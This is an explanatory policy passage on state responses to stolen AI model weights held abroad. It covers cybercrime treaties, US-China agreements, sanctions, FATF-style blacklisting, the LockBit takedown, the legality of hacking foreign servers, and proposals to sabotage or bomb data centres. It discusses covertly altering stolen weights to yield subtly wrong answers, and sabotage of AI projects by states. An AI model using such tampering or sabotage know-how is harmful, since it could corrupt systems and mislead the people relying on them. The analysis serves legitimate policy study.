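A home state can offer the host state a bargain, punish companies or the country itself, break into the server holding the weights, or in the extreme case destroy the building that houses it. In the earlier example, copies of the engineer's stolen model ended up in Singapore, Malaysia and Shanghai. The first two governments would probably help if someone showed them good evidence. China is therefore the hard case, and the harsher measures also carry the most risk there.

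### What the cybercrime treaties require

The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and most of Europe. Members must make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. Their police must have the power to search computers, copy data and block the holder's access to it. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night, and a member that preserves data at another's request must keep it for at least 60 days.

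A break-in at an AI laboratory clearly falls under the convention, but the engineer's copying may not, because his job may have entitled him to open the file. The convention does not make it an offence to steal trade secrets or keep a stolen file. Members may also refuse a request for help if they think granting it would harm their sovereignty or security.

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police access data stored in another member country without asking its government, but only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. A thief is unlikely to agree, though a cloud customer whose account the thief had used might. Russia, which has long objected to this article, had not joined the convention as of 2025, and neither had China, Malaysia or Singapore.

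The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. More than 60 states, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and does not appear to have reached 40 ratifications by late 2026.

The UN treaty's list of crimes resembles the Budapest Convention's, but members must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Theft of trade secrets can carry ten years in prison under both American and Chinese law, so the treaty could cover the engineer's case even if he never broke into anything.

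However, the UN treaty also lets a state refuse to help on grounds of sovereignty or security, and it doesn't allow any state to act on another's territory. Human rights groups and technology companies opposed it because governments could use it to demand data about their critics. If the United States joined, it would accept that risk in return for a right to make requests that China could still refuse. Neither treaty helps with openly published weights, since downloading them is rarely a crime.

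### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

The closest precedent for a bargain over stolen weights is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The United States was preparing sanctions at the time. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement did not cover spying for military purposes, so a Chinese agency that stole weights for its own use could have claimed to be complying.

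Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that he was not looking to open up American AI to China, because the United States was ahead.

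None of the announced results of the US-China summit in Shenzhen on November 19 concerns stolen or published weights. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, he announced an agreement that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

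The incident channel could still help if a private group in China were using a stolen model to attack targets in both countries, because Chinese police would have their own reasons to find the group. If a Chinese agency had the model, a warning would only reveal what American intelligence knew and give the agency time to move the file.

### Sanctions on companies

The United States can punish the Shanghai company without China's agreement. The Treasury can freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, and foreign banks often follow because they need access to dollars. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The Commerce Department can also put the company on the Entity List.

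Sanctions have a mixed record. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged them at least partly successful in 34 percent of 204 cases, and in about half of those with modest aims. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five, because military force or something else explained most of the others. Even if getting a company to delete a file counts as a modest aim, nobody could confirm the deletion, and the government imposing the sanctions would not know when to lift them.

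A company on the US Entity List can suffer badly and still recover, as Huawei did. The United States added Huawei to the list in 2019, and the company's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 its revenue was close to the 2020 peak again, and it was selling phones and AI accelerators with Chinese-made chips. Sanctions would threaten a Shanghai company more if it wanted to sell access to a stolen model abroad than if it used the model only in China.

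Companies can also avoid a list by changing their structure. According to the Atlantic Council, makers of spyware, software that secretly monitors phones, opened foreign subsidiaries to get around export controls at home. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used one to reach European customers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it then suspended the change as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) sets the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extends it.

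### Threatening the host's trade

The November 2026 rule on remote access to accelerators goes further by putting pressure on countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their exports to the United States. BIS will also consider how well a country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS when a company applies to ship chips to one of the five countries that the rule singles out. WilmerHale notes that BIS may add countries to the five.

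Malaysia has good reason to take the threat seriously, because it sold the United States more than $50 billion worth of goods in 2024. But Malaysia also does about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing, so any restriction would hurt American companies too. The threat also concerns evasion of a rule on chips, so it would not clearly apply to a government that sheltered stolen weights on lawfully bought accelerators with no Chinese customer involved.

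China can answer threats with its own. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new American rule came out. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. The tariff truce between the two countries runs only until January 10, 2027, so a dispute over one stolen model could become very expensive for both.

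### Does blacklisting change a country's laws?

The best evidence on how to deal with an uncooperative host country comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. Russia was on the first list. It passed a law against money laundering in 2001, and the FATF removed it in October 2002. By October 2006 the FATF had removed all 23.

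The FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline, while the "black list" in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists work because banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier, so they ask more questions, charge more or refuse the business. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Some studies have found little or no effect, and it is hard to separate the effect of the listing from that of the problems that led to it.

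In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) and earlier work, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed states criminalised terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted states, especially if they depended heavily on international finance. This is fairly strong evidence that listing leads states to change their laws, though passing a law is easier than enforcing it.

Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2020 its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. The listing therefore produced some cooperation, but neither it nor American aid persuaded Pakistan to close the Taliban's refuge. North Korea has been on the black list since 2011 and has changed very little, presumably because it had hardly any banking business left to lose.

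A similar list for AI could name countries that let data centres rent out accelerators without identifying customers, or whose police ignored well-documented reports of stolen weights. It would probably sway Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, since both need foreign chips and investment. The Emirates spent two years on the FATF's grey list and tightened enforcement to get off it. But governments have not agreed on any standard that a country could be accused of breaking.

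Powerful countries can also keep themselves off a list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but never blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. China is a member of the FATF and would be very unlikely to support an AI list that named it.

### How police shut down LockBit

If threats fail, the home state can go after the servers. The police operation against LockBit in February 2024 shows what this can achieve, though it relied on many governments' consent. LockBit ran ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to the US Justice Department, the group had attacked more than 2,000 victims and collected over $120 million. Its leader supplied the software, and other hackers, known as affiliates, carried out most of the attacks for a share of the money.

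Police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took over LockBit's main website and the system its affiliates used. They took down 34 servers in Europe, the United States and Australia and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. They also obtained the source code and over 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. Officers arrested one person in Poland and one in Ukraine.

LockBit had a new website running five days later. Its leader said that the police had got in through software he had failed to update, and that they had missed his backup servers.

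The group took much longer to recover its reputation. Police had displayed the affiliates' usernames on LockBit's website, and in May 2024 the American, British and Australian governments identified the leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, and imposed sanctions on him. The National Crime Agency said that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly LockBit attacks in Britain by 73 percent. But Russia has not handed Khoroshev over, and the group released a new version of its software in September 2025.

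A company selling access to a stolen model would have the same weakness as LockBit, because customers would leave if they thought the police were reading their requests.

### Entering a server without permission

None of LockBit's 34 servers was in Russia, but police have occasionally broken into computers there without the government's permission. In 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers to Seattle for a fake job interview and recorded their passwords as they logged in to their computers in Russia. Agents then used the passwords to copy files from those computers. An American judge accepted the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

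In November 2016 US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, broke into accounts that Islamic State used to distribute propaganda. It deleted files and changed the passwords. Some of the servers were in friendly countries far from the war, and *The Washington Post* reported that American officials disagreed over whether to warn those governments. They eventually notified about 15. Much of the material soon reappeared on other servers.

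*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how governments disagree about whether such an entry breaks international law. France and the African Union consider any unauthorised entry by a state into computers on another state's territory a breach of sovereignty, whatever its effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of legal experts, instead counts a remote operation as a breach if it causes physical damage, stops equipment from working, or interferes with government functions. Most Western states take roughly this view.

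Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. It relies on the older ban on intervention, which covers only attempts to coerce a state in matters it is free to decide for itself. The United States has avoided a clear position. Kurosaki explains that both countries want to keep their intelligence services free to enter foreign networks. The table shows how the three views apply to operations by a foreign intelligence service or military.

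| Operation | British view | Effects test | French and African Union view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying records from the server | Lawful | Probably lawful | Breach |
| Deleting only the stolen weights | Probably lawful | Disputed | Breach |
| Permanently disabling the server | Breach only if it coerces the state | Breach | Breach |

The *Tallinn Manual* records no agreement on whether deleting data on a server abroad breaches sovereignty if the machine keeps working. According to the manual, however, police who take over a server abroad without consent breach sovereignty even if they damage nothing, because law enforcement is a government function. The same deletion could therefore be lawful when done by an intelligence agency but unlawful when done by police.

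The permissive views limit how countries can respond when their weights are stolen. A foreign state that copies weights leaves the laboratory's machines working, so it has probably not breached sovereignty under the effects test, and the British view gives even less protection. Kurosaki points out that the victim would have no right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop breaking international law. It could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats. If the United States adopted the French view, it could call the theft illegal, but most American intelligence operations in foreign networks would be illegal too.

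Even the French view would not give the United States a general right to delete copies. A state may take countermeasures only against another state that is responsible for a breach of international law. If the engineer stole the model for his own profit, the theft was not a breach by China. American lawyers would have to argue that China broke its duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states, and governments disagree about how far that duty applies to computers.

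### Why deleting one copy proves nothing

The LockBit raid produced some evidence that promises to delete stolen files are unreliable. The gang had also stolen victims' data and threatened to publish it, and police found data on its servers from victims who had paid to have it deleted.

A government that breaks into the Shanghai company's server has a similar problem. It may find and delete the weights and confirm that they are gone from that machine, but it can't confirm that no other copies exist. The holder can alter the server's records, and a copy saved to a drive and stored offline may leave no record there. A search for the file's digital fingerprint would miss encrypted or fine-tuned copies.

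Deleting the file also reveals to the holder that someone has been inside the network. The holder will restore the weights from a backup, close the gap and perhaps disconnect the new server from the internet. An intelligence service that stays quiet can learn who uses the model, what they use it for and where other copies are, so it will often prefer to leave the file alone. If the model is being used in an attack, however, taking it offline for a few hours could be worth losing that access.

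Changing some of the weights so that the model gives subtly wrong answers would be harder to notice than deleting them. This might do more damage for a while, because the holder would trust the answers. But comparing the weights with a backup would reveal the change, and the holder could restore the originals in minutes.

Sabotaging equipment can have longer-lasting effects. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year. Someone who loses eight accelerators could rent or buy others much faster.

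### Should governments bomb data centres?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made the best-known argument for force in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. He proposed an international agreement to stop large training runs, and wrote that countries should be willing to use an air strike to destroy a data centre that broke it. In his view, a war between states would be less dangerous than letting the training continue. Most people who reject the proposal think the danger from AI is much lower, or the danger of nuclear war higher, than he does.

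*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals will deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they could disrupt its project, first by hacking and eventually by attacking its data centres. The paper recommends building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

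Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that relying on sabotage would be stable. A government cannot easily tell how far along a rival's secret project is, so it may attack too early or not at all. The rival can spread its computing power over many sites or put it underground, and may retaliate. The argument for sabotage is stronger the more a project depends on a few enormous buildings.

Both proposals are meant to stop the training of more powerful models, which requires tens of thousands of linked accelerators. They are poorly suited to stolen weights, because someone else has already trained the model, which may be running on a single server in a hospital basement or office block.

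Recent events suggest that data centres are easy to hit but that their contents can be moved. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon advised its customers there to move their workloads to other regions.

The legal case is also weak. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack. Stealing or storing a file is not an armed attack. If a group were using a stolen model to cause deaths, for example by disabling hospitals, the victim state might have a claim to self-defence. The United States argues that it may then act in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attackers, as it did against Islamic State in Syria, but many governments reject that doctrine. A state that attacked a data centre would also have to consider its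 other customers, whose records and services would be destroyed along with the weights.

Governments have mostly used the doctrine to justify attacks in weak states, where many of the raids on rebel sanctuaries also took place. The drive would be hard to find in a weak state, and a strike on the company in Shanghai would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country.
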